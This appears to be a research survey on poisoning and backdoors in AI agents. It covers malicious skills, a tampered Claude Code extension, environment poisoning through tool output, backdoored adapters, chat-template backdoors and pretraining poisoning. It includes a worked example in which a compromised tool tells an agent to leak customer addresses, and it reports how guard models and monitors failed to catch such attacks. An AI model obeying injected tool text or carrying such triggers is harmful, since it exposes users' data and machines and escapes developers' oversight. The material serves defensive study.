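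Security experts wrote 81 malicious skills by hand, and the team had Claude Opus 4.6 turn them into a set of 1,070. The team then tested each skill in eight combinations of agent framework and model by asking the agent to process a file with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results, and its grades closely matched those of two human experts who graded a tenth of the sample.

| Framework and model | Wrote or ran the malicious code | Ran it | Ended in an error |
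|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

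The paper's headline attack success rates, 11.6% to 33.5%, include cases in which the agent wrote the malicious code but never ran it. The share in which the agent ran the code, 2.3% to 27.1%, is a better guide to immediate damage. Two set-ups crashed or timed out in more than 60% of trials, and the paper counts those trials as failed attacks. Without them, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the malicious code 72% of the time, though the completed trials may not be representative.

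Hiding the code in documentation helped the attacker. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code carried out 25 attacks with this method, but none of the 1,070 that used plain written instructions. The abstract makes this difference look much larger than it is by setting the 0% beside the headline range.

The number of malicious skills that ran depended heavily on the agent framework. Claude Code has its own permission checks, while OpenHands relied on the model to refuse. GLM-4.7 ran 26 of the malicious skills in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6 ran 25 in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, so most of the increase must have come from skills it had not refused. This makes it hard to accept Qu and colleagues' argument, based on those five skills, that permission checks are nearly redundant for a model with strong safety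 training. The two frameworks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show which check made the difference.

Short, ordinary-looking changes worked best. The only skill that all three models ran in Claude Code was a nine-line script that added an outside package source to pip's settings, which resembles routine set-up work. The attacker can then supply packages whenever the developer installs something, even long after the session with the skill has ended. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote similar files. Its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works, allows them because developers have good reasons to keep such files in a project.

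Qu and colleagues later tried a scanner that caught 90.7% of the skills. Of the 99 it missed, a model also failed to refuse 27. After the team reported its findings, the OpenHands developers added a warning to the agent's instructions that content from a code repository is untrusted. The agent then refused all three attacks that had worked before, but three cases are too few to show how reliable such a warning is.

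The experiment began with the malicious skill already loaded, so it did not measure how often users would install such a skill. One marketplace listed more than 631,000 skills and did not require a security review.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, the company behind Composer 2, makes a code editor and runs a marketplace of extensions for it. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. until 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users received it.

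OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found 66 extra lines at the start of one file. Everything else matched the official version. The added lines ran first and tried to let the attacker log in to the machine remotely. They put the attacker's key on the list of accepted keys, tried to turn on the remote login service, and opened a connection to the attacker's server. They also installed a separate program to keep the connection going, so uninstalling the extension did not end the attack. (This "backdoor" is a way into a computer, which has nothing to do with a backdoor in a model's weights.)

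Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension didn't have on most machines. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to those machines, but the extension still sent details such as the user name and the names of environment variables. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline.

The next day, OpenSourceMalware blamed Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reported that Open VSX never had the malware and that the attacker had placed the altered copies in the cache, the temporary store from which Cursor delivered extensions to users. Neither Anthropic nor Open VSX could have prevented this by checking what they published, and a user who compared the registry's copy with Anthropic's would have found no difference.

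### From plugins to training data

The attacker's path to Cursor's marketplace began with training data. Cursor kept traces of its coding agent's sessions for training models and shared some of them with Fireworks, which provided training and model hosting. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks was breached twice in October. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used this key to copy the traces.

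A few of the traces contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into some of the staff's online tools, found more credentials there, and used one of those to alter the extension. Cursor says the traces exposed fewer than 0.05% of users. That was still enough, because an attacker may need only one working key, and a coding agent's trace can include any file the agent opened or any text a tool returned.

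The key that leaked from Fireworks was read-only, so the attacker could not have used it to add poisoned examples to the stored traces. Cursor's account lists what the attacker copied and reports no changes to training data.

The other incidents also mostly involved stealing credentials and private data, except for the failed attempt to delete files through Amazon Q. No published account of these incidents describes a model learning anything from a tampered plugin, and several of the attacks would have left little for a model to learn. Training data from postmark-mcp sessions would have contained ordinary requests and confirmations, because the blind copy never appeared in anything the model read or wrote. Drift's stolen tokens left no trace in the chat agent's conversations either.

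With the poisoned skills, by contrast, the agent writes the malicious code itself. The trace then contains that code alongside a task the agent completed as the user asked. Developers often select training examples by whether the task succeeded, and this trace would pass that test.

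## How a tampered tool plants a backdoor in the next model

An agent can complete a user's task and follow an attacker's instruction in the same session. If the developer keeps the trace because the task succeeded, the training set will include an example of the agent obeying the attacker. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues call this *environment poisoning* in *Malice in Agentland* (2025). The attacker only needs to control something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a tool's output, and doesn't need access to the dataset or the training machines.

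### From the order-lookup tool to the student

Suppose an intruder has taken over the server behind the bicycle firm's order-lookup tool while the teacher is working through its 5,000 sample conversations.

1. In a sample conversation, a customer asks when a bicycle will arrive. The teacher calls the tool with the order number.
2. The server returns the delivery date, followed by a sentence telling AI agents to repeat the lookup with the customer's name and home address attached.
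3. The teacher treats this as one of the tool's rules and makes the second call, which hands the details to the intruder. It then tells the customer that the bicycle will arrive on Thursday.
4. The firm's script checks the answer against the order record. Thursday is correct, so the script saves the trace.
5. During fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make each of the teacher's steps more likely, given everything that came before it. After an ordinary delivery status, the next step is a reply to the customer. After a status with the extra sentence, it is the second lookup.
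6. The firm puts the student on its website. When the server returns the extra sentence again, the student sends out a real customer's address.

Developers usually train the student only on the agent's own turns. User messages and tool output serve as context, as Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kerkoporta*. The student therefore doesn't learn to write the injected sentence, but this training method gives no protection because the student still learns what to do when such a sentence appears.

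The intruder could stop injecting text once the firm has recorded its traces and resume months later, when the student is live. Anyone who inspected the tool in between would find nothing wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and finds that a gap between planting an attack and activating it recurs across attacks on agents.

### Testing three ways in

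In a study led from the software company ServiceNow, Boisvert and colleagues tested environment poisoning alongside two older attacks. In one, direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training traces. In the other, the attacker publishes a backdoored base model, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data.

The team used two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, with 115 test tasks for an online shop and 25 for an airline. WebArena-Lite has 165 web-browsing tasks. In each test the attacker wanted the agent to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server. The team also measured the task success rate, the share of tests in which the agent completed the user's task.

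| What the attacker controls | What the team did | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Some training traces | Added poisoned examples to 4,000 shop examples or 45,000 web examples | 97.13% with 100 poisoned shop examples; 99.1% with 454 poisoned web examples |
| The base model | Fine-tuned a heavily poisoned model on clean data | Above 90% on τ-Bench; 100% on WebArena |
| A tool or web page the teacher uses | Recorded a teacher in the tampered environment and trained a student on the traces | 100% on τ-Bench; 91.65% on WebArena |

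An agent can leak data only if it has a way to send it. Boisvert and colleagues gave their web agent an extra action for calling outside services, which many real agents lack. They suggest that an attacker could instead get an agent to change permissions, delete data or send email through an approved connection.

In the τ-Bench version of environment poisoning, a tampered tool added instructions to its output, which poisoned 200 of the 4,000 training examples. The web attack faced more checks. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, explored websites under assigned personalities. Every few steps, another copy wrote a goal that would explain the explorer's actions, and a further copy scored how well the trace fitted that goal. The pipeline kept only high-scoring traces. The attacker hid text in the pages where human visitors would not see it, and this still produced 1,242 poisoned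 examples out of about 54,000.

The student models performed better after fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 7B's task success rate on τ-Bench rose from 22.61% to 43.77%, and Llama 3.1 8B's on WebArena rose from 0.6% to 16.27%. A developer looking at these scores would conclude that the training had worked.

It is harder to tell whether poisoning lowers performance. In the direct-poisoning tests, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 41.74% of shop tasks after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% when 5% of the data was poisoned. With only 345 test conversations per model, chance could explain that gap. Even if the drop is real, a developer would normally have no clean version of the model to compare it with.

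The attack also depends on the teacher model following the injected instructions. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current teacher would probably follow them less often. However, a tool that appears in every conversation gives the attacker many attempts. If the bicycle firm's teacher followed the instructions in 2% of its 5,000 conversations, the result would be 100 poisoned traces.

### How this differs from prompt injection

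In the environment-poisoning tests, the text that had misled the teacher also served as the student's trigger. To test whether this was just prompt injection, Boisvert and colleagues tried the same text on the student models before any fine-tuning. On τ-Bench, it worked 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 100% after. On WebArena, the rates were 41% and 91.65%.

The students became far more susceptible to that particular text. The bicycle firm's agent, which would otherwise usually ignore the intruder's sentence, would obey it every time.

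It is less clear how much of the increase came from the poison. Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model to use tools and act on what they return, which might make it more likely to follow injected instructions. The web student could hardly complete a task before fine-tuning, and the same inability may sometimes have kept it from carrying out the attacker's instruction. The comparison did not include a student fine-tuned on clean traces from the same teacher, so it could not separate the effect of the poison from that of ordinary fine-tuning.

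The results also don't show whether environment poisoning can plant a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. In the team's formal description, the attacker places a trigger phrase next to the injected instruction, and the student learns to react to the phrase. But the tests used the whole injection as the trigger, not the phrase alone. A student might react to the instruction and ignore the phrase, much as Clarke and colleagues' digit classifier mostly linked the wrong label to the shape instead of the patch.

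In direct poisoning, where the attacker writes the traces, a student model can learn to treat harmless-looking text as a trigger. In one example, a customer asks the agent to check an address, and the tool returns a customer record that ends with a routine legal notice. The agent sends the record to an outside server, though nothing in the notice tells it to, and then completes the request.

### How many poisoned traces it takes

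With direct poisoning on τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect on Qwen 2.5 7B. The attack success rate was 1.02% with 80 examples and 97.13% with 100.

The threshold might differ in another training run. The margins of error in *Malice in Agentland* match the sampling error for 345 test conversations, so they do not cover variation between training runs. The threshold also varied between models. With 200 poisoned examples, the success rate was 47% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and over 99% for the larger versions, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

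On WebArena, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger of about 100 tokens of ordinary prose about website accessibility worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59%, but the model completed fewer ordinary tasks.

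Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples, but their model was smaller and their date trigger was probably harder to learn than a fixed passage of text. Developers can't treat either threshold as a safe limit because they don't know which trigger the attacker has chosen.

### Filtering the traces

Before training on the traces, a developer might screen them with a *guard model*, which is trained to flag dangerous content. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guard models, and none caught more than 7.8% of the malicious actions in directly poisoned data. Only one did well against environment poisoning, and only on the web data, even though this kind of poisoning should be easier to catch because the injected instructions remain in the traces.

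| Guard model | Poisoned web samples caught | Clean web samples flagged | Poisoned τ-Bench samples caught | Clean τ-Bench samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The team thinks the injected text may also have manipulated some of the guard models. A guard model reads the whole trace, including any instructions addressed to AI systems.

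At a detection rate of 69.3%, AprielGuard would miss about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples. (*Malice in Agentland* gives 372, which would correspond to a detection rate of 70%.) Either number is well above the 225 samples that had some effect in the direct-poisoning tests, but below the 454 that gave a 99.1% success rate. Nobody trained a student model on the filtered data, so how well the attack would still work is unknown. It might work better than these thresholds suggest, because the student models already obeyed the injected text some of the time before training.

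By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench, more than the 100 that were enough in direct poisoning. Fewer would probably remain in practice, because the team counted a detection only if the guard model flagged the turn containing the attack. The model often flagged customers' addresses and card numbers, so a developer who deleted every flagged trace would also remove some poisoned traces that were flagged for something other than the attack, along with about half the clean data.

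Checking the finished agent's behaviour helped little. Granite Guardian and another tool, LlamaFirewall, monitored the poisoned students at work and stopped any task they flagged as dangerous. The attack still succeeded every time on τ-Bench. On WebArena, its success rate was 84.55% with LlamaFirewall and 92.73% with Granite Guardian, slightly higher than with no guard. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the tools checking each input or action separately. A customer-service agent may have good reason to send an address to a courier, so a tool would need the rest of the conversation to detect when it doesn't.

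Many proposed defences for agents have even less evidence to support them. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in the literature where a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but someone had tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them.

### Clean training after the poison

If filtering fails, further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models this way, the attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. For τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 examples, 70 of them from the airline domain and the rest from a general collection of tool-calling examples. For WebArena, they used the original training data with every poisoned example removed.

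These backdoors started out unusually strong because the team had added poisoned examples at a rate of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, far more than environment poisoning produced. The full clean fine-tuning on τ-Bench also used only a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. The results therefore don't show that a backdoor from 100 traces would last as well. The clean data also contained no trigger, so it did not contradict the planted behaviour, unlike the examples that weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor.

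The team then tried Watch the Weights, a detector designed to find what a model learned during fine-tuning. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and works out the main directions in which they changed. It then measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on ordinary inputs, and flags any later input for which this measurement falls outside the usual range.

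Watch the Weights caught every triggered input, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless web samples, so a developer couldn't use its alerts to tell which inputs were triggered. On τ-Bench, the team had set the normal range using mostly general tool-calling examples, which made ordinary airline requests look abnormal. Better reference data might help, although on WebArena the detector failed even with 10,000 traces from the same environment.

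Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The team took a τ-Bench model trained on data that was 5% poisoned and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the customer's request. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the training had no chance to penalize the backdoor behavior. Even if the trigger had appeared, the model could have leaked the data and still earned the full reward by completing the request.

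### Microsoft's research on coding agents

Coding agents can run commands, so a backdoor in one can do more harm than leaking a customer's address. In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run code remotely. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, a joint project of Microsoft and Northeastern University that measured how much poisoning such an attack requires.

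In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. This gives the attacker much more control than environment poisoning would, although the trigger still reaches the agent through a tool's output. Syros and colleagues collected about 2,400 traces of a large Qwen model solving programming tasks in Claude Code. They made poisoned versions in which the agent encountered the trigger and then deleted the project, opened the machine to remote control, or set it up to leak every command the user typed. They paired each poisoned trace with a clean version so that the fine-tuned model would link the behaviour to the trigger rather than the surrounding text.

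The students were Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The team tested them on five public code repositories that they had not seen in training. With one poisoned trace for every ten clean ones, or about 240 in total, the command-leaking attack never worked there. With about 600 poisoned traces, average success rates for the three attacks ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%. With about 1,200, they ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%. (Syros and colleagues call this last set-up a 50% poisoning rate, but because they also added the clean versions, the poisoned traces made up a quarter of the final data.)

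That is far more than the 100 examples needed in *Malice in Agentland*, and the choice of test explains at least part of the difference. On tasks similar to the training data, the 600 poisoned traces were already enough for success rates of 85.9% or more. Boisvert and colleagues ran their main τ-Bench tests in the same simulated shop they used for training. When they moved models with 5% poison from the shop to the airline, the attack success rate fell to 82.08% for Qwen 2.5 7B and to 1% for the 3-billion-parameter version. An attacker who tampers with a customer-service tool may not need the backdoor to work elsewhere, because the firm will probably use the student with the same tool.

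The poisoned coding traces also included reasoning in which the agent noticed the trigger and decided to act on it. Without it, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. A developer who read the model's reasoning might therefore spot the attack, though Syros and colleagues point to other research in which models learned to misbehave while their reasoning looked innocent.

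Poisoning made both models worse at programming, so the team tried to repair the damage with a short round of reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, had dropped from 31% to 24.1%. After 12 training steps it reached 35.6%, and the attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, had dropped from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover with the extra training. Much of that loss came from runs that hit the time limit.

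Testing such a model in the wrong agent framework could also miss the backdoor. The researchers made a version that attacked only when Claude Code offered a particular tool. The attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger. When they removed the tool or used another framework, the trigger had no effect.

### Reinforcement-learning environments from outside suppliers

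A *reinforcement-learning environment* for an agent typically contains a set of tasks, the simulated computer or website where the agent works on them, and code that scores the result. A developer who gets an environment from an outside supplier relies on that supplier for all three. Research has shown that attackers can exploit parts of this arrangement, but the experiments described here did not test an environment bought from a supplier.

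An attacker can poison the training tasks without tampering with the scoring code. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, mixed about 200 poisoned tasks into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 and produced models that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. Attackers can also exploit the surrounding software. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes attacks through reused third-party components in deep reinforcement learning, though not on language models.

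In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can contact an attacker's server during training. They first fine-tuned models on data that included examples of an agent forwarding the user's question to the server. The models then forwarded questions at most 0.2% of the time, rarely enough for ordinary testing to miss it. Next, the researchers ran reinforcement learning with tasks and scoring that had not been tampered with.

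The server usually returned correct answers, so the rare attempts that used it earned more reward than attempts without it, and training made them more common. Qwen3-8B did not contact the server in the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so on nearly every training question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%. On new kinds of question, the rates were roughly 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude. Reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour only when the fine-tuning data contained enough poison, and 2% was too little.

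The server could also teach the model things unrelated to the task. Lai and colleagues had it return each answer with an instruction to copy a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer. Qwen copied the recommendation, got the answer right and earned the reward. Over 380 training steps, Qwen went from mentioning the brand in 7% of its answers to separate questions about printers to mentioning it in 68%, and the preference appeared even when it did not contact the server. When the server sent insecure code instead of the advertisement, the share of Qwen's programs for new tasks that were insecure rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but continued to send questions to the server.

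A tool inside a bought environment could return text in the same way. The model would not need earlier poisoning to start using the tool, because the tasks would require it. This is an inference from these results, and the model would still have to obey the text. Lai and colleagues' attack also required an open internet connection during training, so a developer could have stopped it by blocking outside traffic. That would not stop a supplier's tool running inside the environment from returning text that the model learns from.

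## Backdoored base models and adapters, and how to test for them

A developer can also download a base model or adapter that someone else has trained to contain a backdoor. Planting a backdoor this way is easier for the attacker than tampering with a tool, because nobody filters the attacker's training data and the attacker can train and test until the backdoor works before publishing the file.

### Why benchmark scores look normal

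A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, so if none of them contains the trigger, the score measures only the model's ordinary ability. Testing on realistic questions can also miss a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one in 100,000 customer messages, a test on 1,000 real messages has about a 1% chance of including it.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove such a backdoor either. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder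 to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that models with unremarkable triggers, such as the current year in a system prompt, pass standard safety evaluations.

Many people download models that a stranger has altered. One common alteration is *abliteration*, which subtracts the direction in a model's weights that produces refusals, so the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored seven-billion-parameter model and ran it in OpenAI's Codex. The model sent out a project's credentials as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* warns that any edited model, including one with a merged adapter, could hold a backdoor like this.

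### How a small adapter changes a large model

A model's layers consist mostly of grids of weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a grid, W. A LoRA adapter leaves W alone and stores two much smaller grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted layer then uses

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of *rank* 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as W.

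Inside the model, a list of numbers, x, represents the text at each position. The original layer computes Wx, and the adapted layer computes Wx + B(Ax). Each row of A measures how strongly x matches some pattern, and the corresponding column of B determines what to add to the output when it does. If one row matches only text that contains the trigger, its score is close to zero for all other text, so it adds almost nothing. When the trigger appears, the score rises sharply and the corresponding column of B shifts the output towards the attacker's choice.

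In real adapters, training spreads the backdoor behaviour over many layers and mixes it with the adapter's advertised skill. A small file is still enough because the base model can already write insecure code or call a tool, and the adapter only has to change when it does so.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada backdoored five open-weight models with different designs, using one adapter per model. Each model inserted malicious code when it worked on particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally.

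Users often *merge* an adapter, which means computing W + BA and saving the result as an ordinary model. Apart from rounding, the merged model gives the same output as the base model with the adapter attached, so the backdoor remains, but there is no longer a separate adapter file to inspect or remove. A buyer who has the exact base model can subtract its weights to recover BA, but this doesn't show how BA changes the model's behavior.

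Merging two adapters into a base model with weights W gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. A backdoor in the first adapter may survive, but the second changes the numbers that reach later layers, which could weaken or strengthen the backdoor. Some merging methods average the A matrices and the B matrices separately before multiplying them, so the result includes B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither adapter contained. The merged model therefore needs to be tested even if each adapter has already been tested alone.

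### An hour and less than $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). She used ten malicious training examples to plant a backdoor that made the model execute remote code, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026).

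Ten is far fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed for their German backdoor, or the 750 in *SilentCall*. Those experiments tested the effect of poisoned training data, whereas someone who publishes a model controls the whole training run and can raise the learning rate, repeat the poisoned examples and discard failed attempts. The minimum numbers from data-poisoning experiments are therefore no reason to trust a downloaded model.

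In October, Pillar Security announced another backdoor, BadEngram, in open-weight models, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026).

Semgrep concluded that nobody can properly audit model weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that access to the weights makes an audit possible, since comparing weights, reconstructing triggers and reading a model's internal activity all require it. Customers of a closed model can do none of this, and the provider can change the model without telling them. flyingpenguin also points out that a malicious fine-tune has a different checksum from the original, so it can't affect anyone who accepts only the original file.

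Checksums help fewer users than they seem to. Developers of large models typically publish the full-size weights, but many people run *quantised* copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Volunteers make most of these copies. A quantised copy never matches the original's checksum, even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A model download contains the weights and a *chat template*, a short program that turns a conversation into the text format the model learned in training. The template adds the markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies, and it runs every time the model answers. GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

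In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing only the chat template. Fewer than ten added lines check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template inserts a hidden instruction before the developer's own. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original.

Pillar Security first demonstrated the attack on one model. The company's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes how its researchers then teamed up with Fujitsu to test whether the attack worked more widely. They tested 18 models from seven families on four programs for running models. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address, the models did so more than 80% of the time. The team measured no loss of quality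 when the trigger was absent.

The attack also worked on agents. In 3,868 test runs on two agent security benchmarks, it got past every prompt injection defence the benchmarks offered. These defences check what users type and what tools return before the template adds its instruction. The team also used tampered templates to steal credentials through a browsing agent and to plant malicious code through OpenHands, the coding agent in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

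Hugging Face's security scans flagged none of the tampered files. Scans for malicious code look for commands that harm the computer, and the code in these files only assembles text. An older flaw in one program for running GGUF models let a template take over the machine, but fixing that flaw doesn't prevent this kind of tampering.

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this one is easy to remove by replacing the template with the original developer's version. Checking templates on a large scale also looks practical, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different chat templates. A platform could compare each template with the official versions and have people read the ones that don't match.

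Some formats also store the *computational graph*, a list of the operations that turn the weights and the input into an answer. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) altered the graph to bypass a model's safeguards. A test that examines only the weights would miss this change too.

### Backdoors from the pretraining data

A base model may have a backdoor that its publisher doesn't know about. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's command even if every later stage of training was clean.

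The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent with three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The malicious command downloaded a script from the attacker's address and ran it, so the attacker could change the script at any time.

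The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's everyday requests without further work by the attacker.

The abstract reports an attack success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model. To calculate it, the researchers gave the model about 1,000 requests, sampled 32 answers to each, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained the command. The share of individual answers that contained the command, which they also report, is much lower.

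| Model size | File-path trigger: any of 32 answers | File-path trigger: single answer | Rare-character trigger: any of 32 answers | Rare-character trigger: single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single request to the largest model would have about a 50% chance of causing an attack if it contained the file-path trigger, but less than a 2% chance if it contained the rare characters.

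Hu and colleagues defend the higher figure by arguing that an agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But 32 answers to one request are not equivalent to one answer each to 32 different requests. If every request had a 1.8% chance of success per answer, 44% of requests (1 − (1 − 0.018)³²) would produce the command at least once in 32 answers. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. The researchers also counted commands the model wrote without running them. An AI judge rated 98.5% of the commands it checked for the file-path trigger as ones that would have worked.

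The success rate rose with model size, although all three models were trained on the same amount of text and poisoned data. Results varied widely between training runs, especially for the middle-sized model, whose any-of-32 rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has tested that.

The wording of the poisoned documents mattered more than anything else the team varied. Some were sample conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and wrote the command. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was 3.2% after the sample conversations and 92.7% after the ordinary texts. A filter for suspicious conversations would have missed the ordinary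 texts, which were more dangerous.

An outsider would struggle to plant this much poison, which at 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. By Graf and colleagues' estimate of how often injected comments reach a pretraining dataset, an attacker would have to post on roughly 385 million web pages. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare characters, the largest model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of requests, but in only 0.07% of individual answers. With 250 documents, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the attack failed in every case tested. A dishonest publisher wouldn't face this obstacle, because it could add half a million documents to its own training data.

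General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Even a test that included the trigger could have missed the backdoor if it was run straight after pretraining. At that stage, the largest model wrote the command in 3.8% of answers to requests with the file-path trigger, compared with 48.7% after the first round of clean fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the low initial rate to the base model not yet having learned the format of a conversation. A buyer could therefore test a base model, find nothing, and then bring out the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

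### Searching for the trigger

The most direct way to prove that a model has a backdoor is to find an input that triggers it. Trying every possible phrase would take far too long, so Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, extracts candidate phrases from the model itself. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

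1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and measures three effects: whether the model processes the string almost separately from the question, whether its next words become more predictable, and how far its answers depart from its usual ones.
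4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the real trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The 41 models came from seven model families and several fine-tuning methods, but all had learned the same response to the same trigger.

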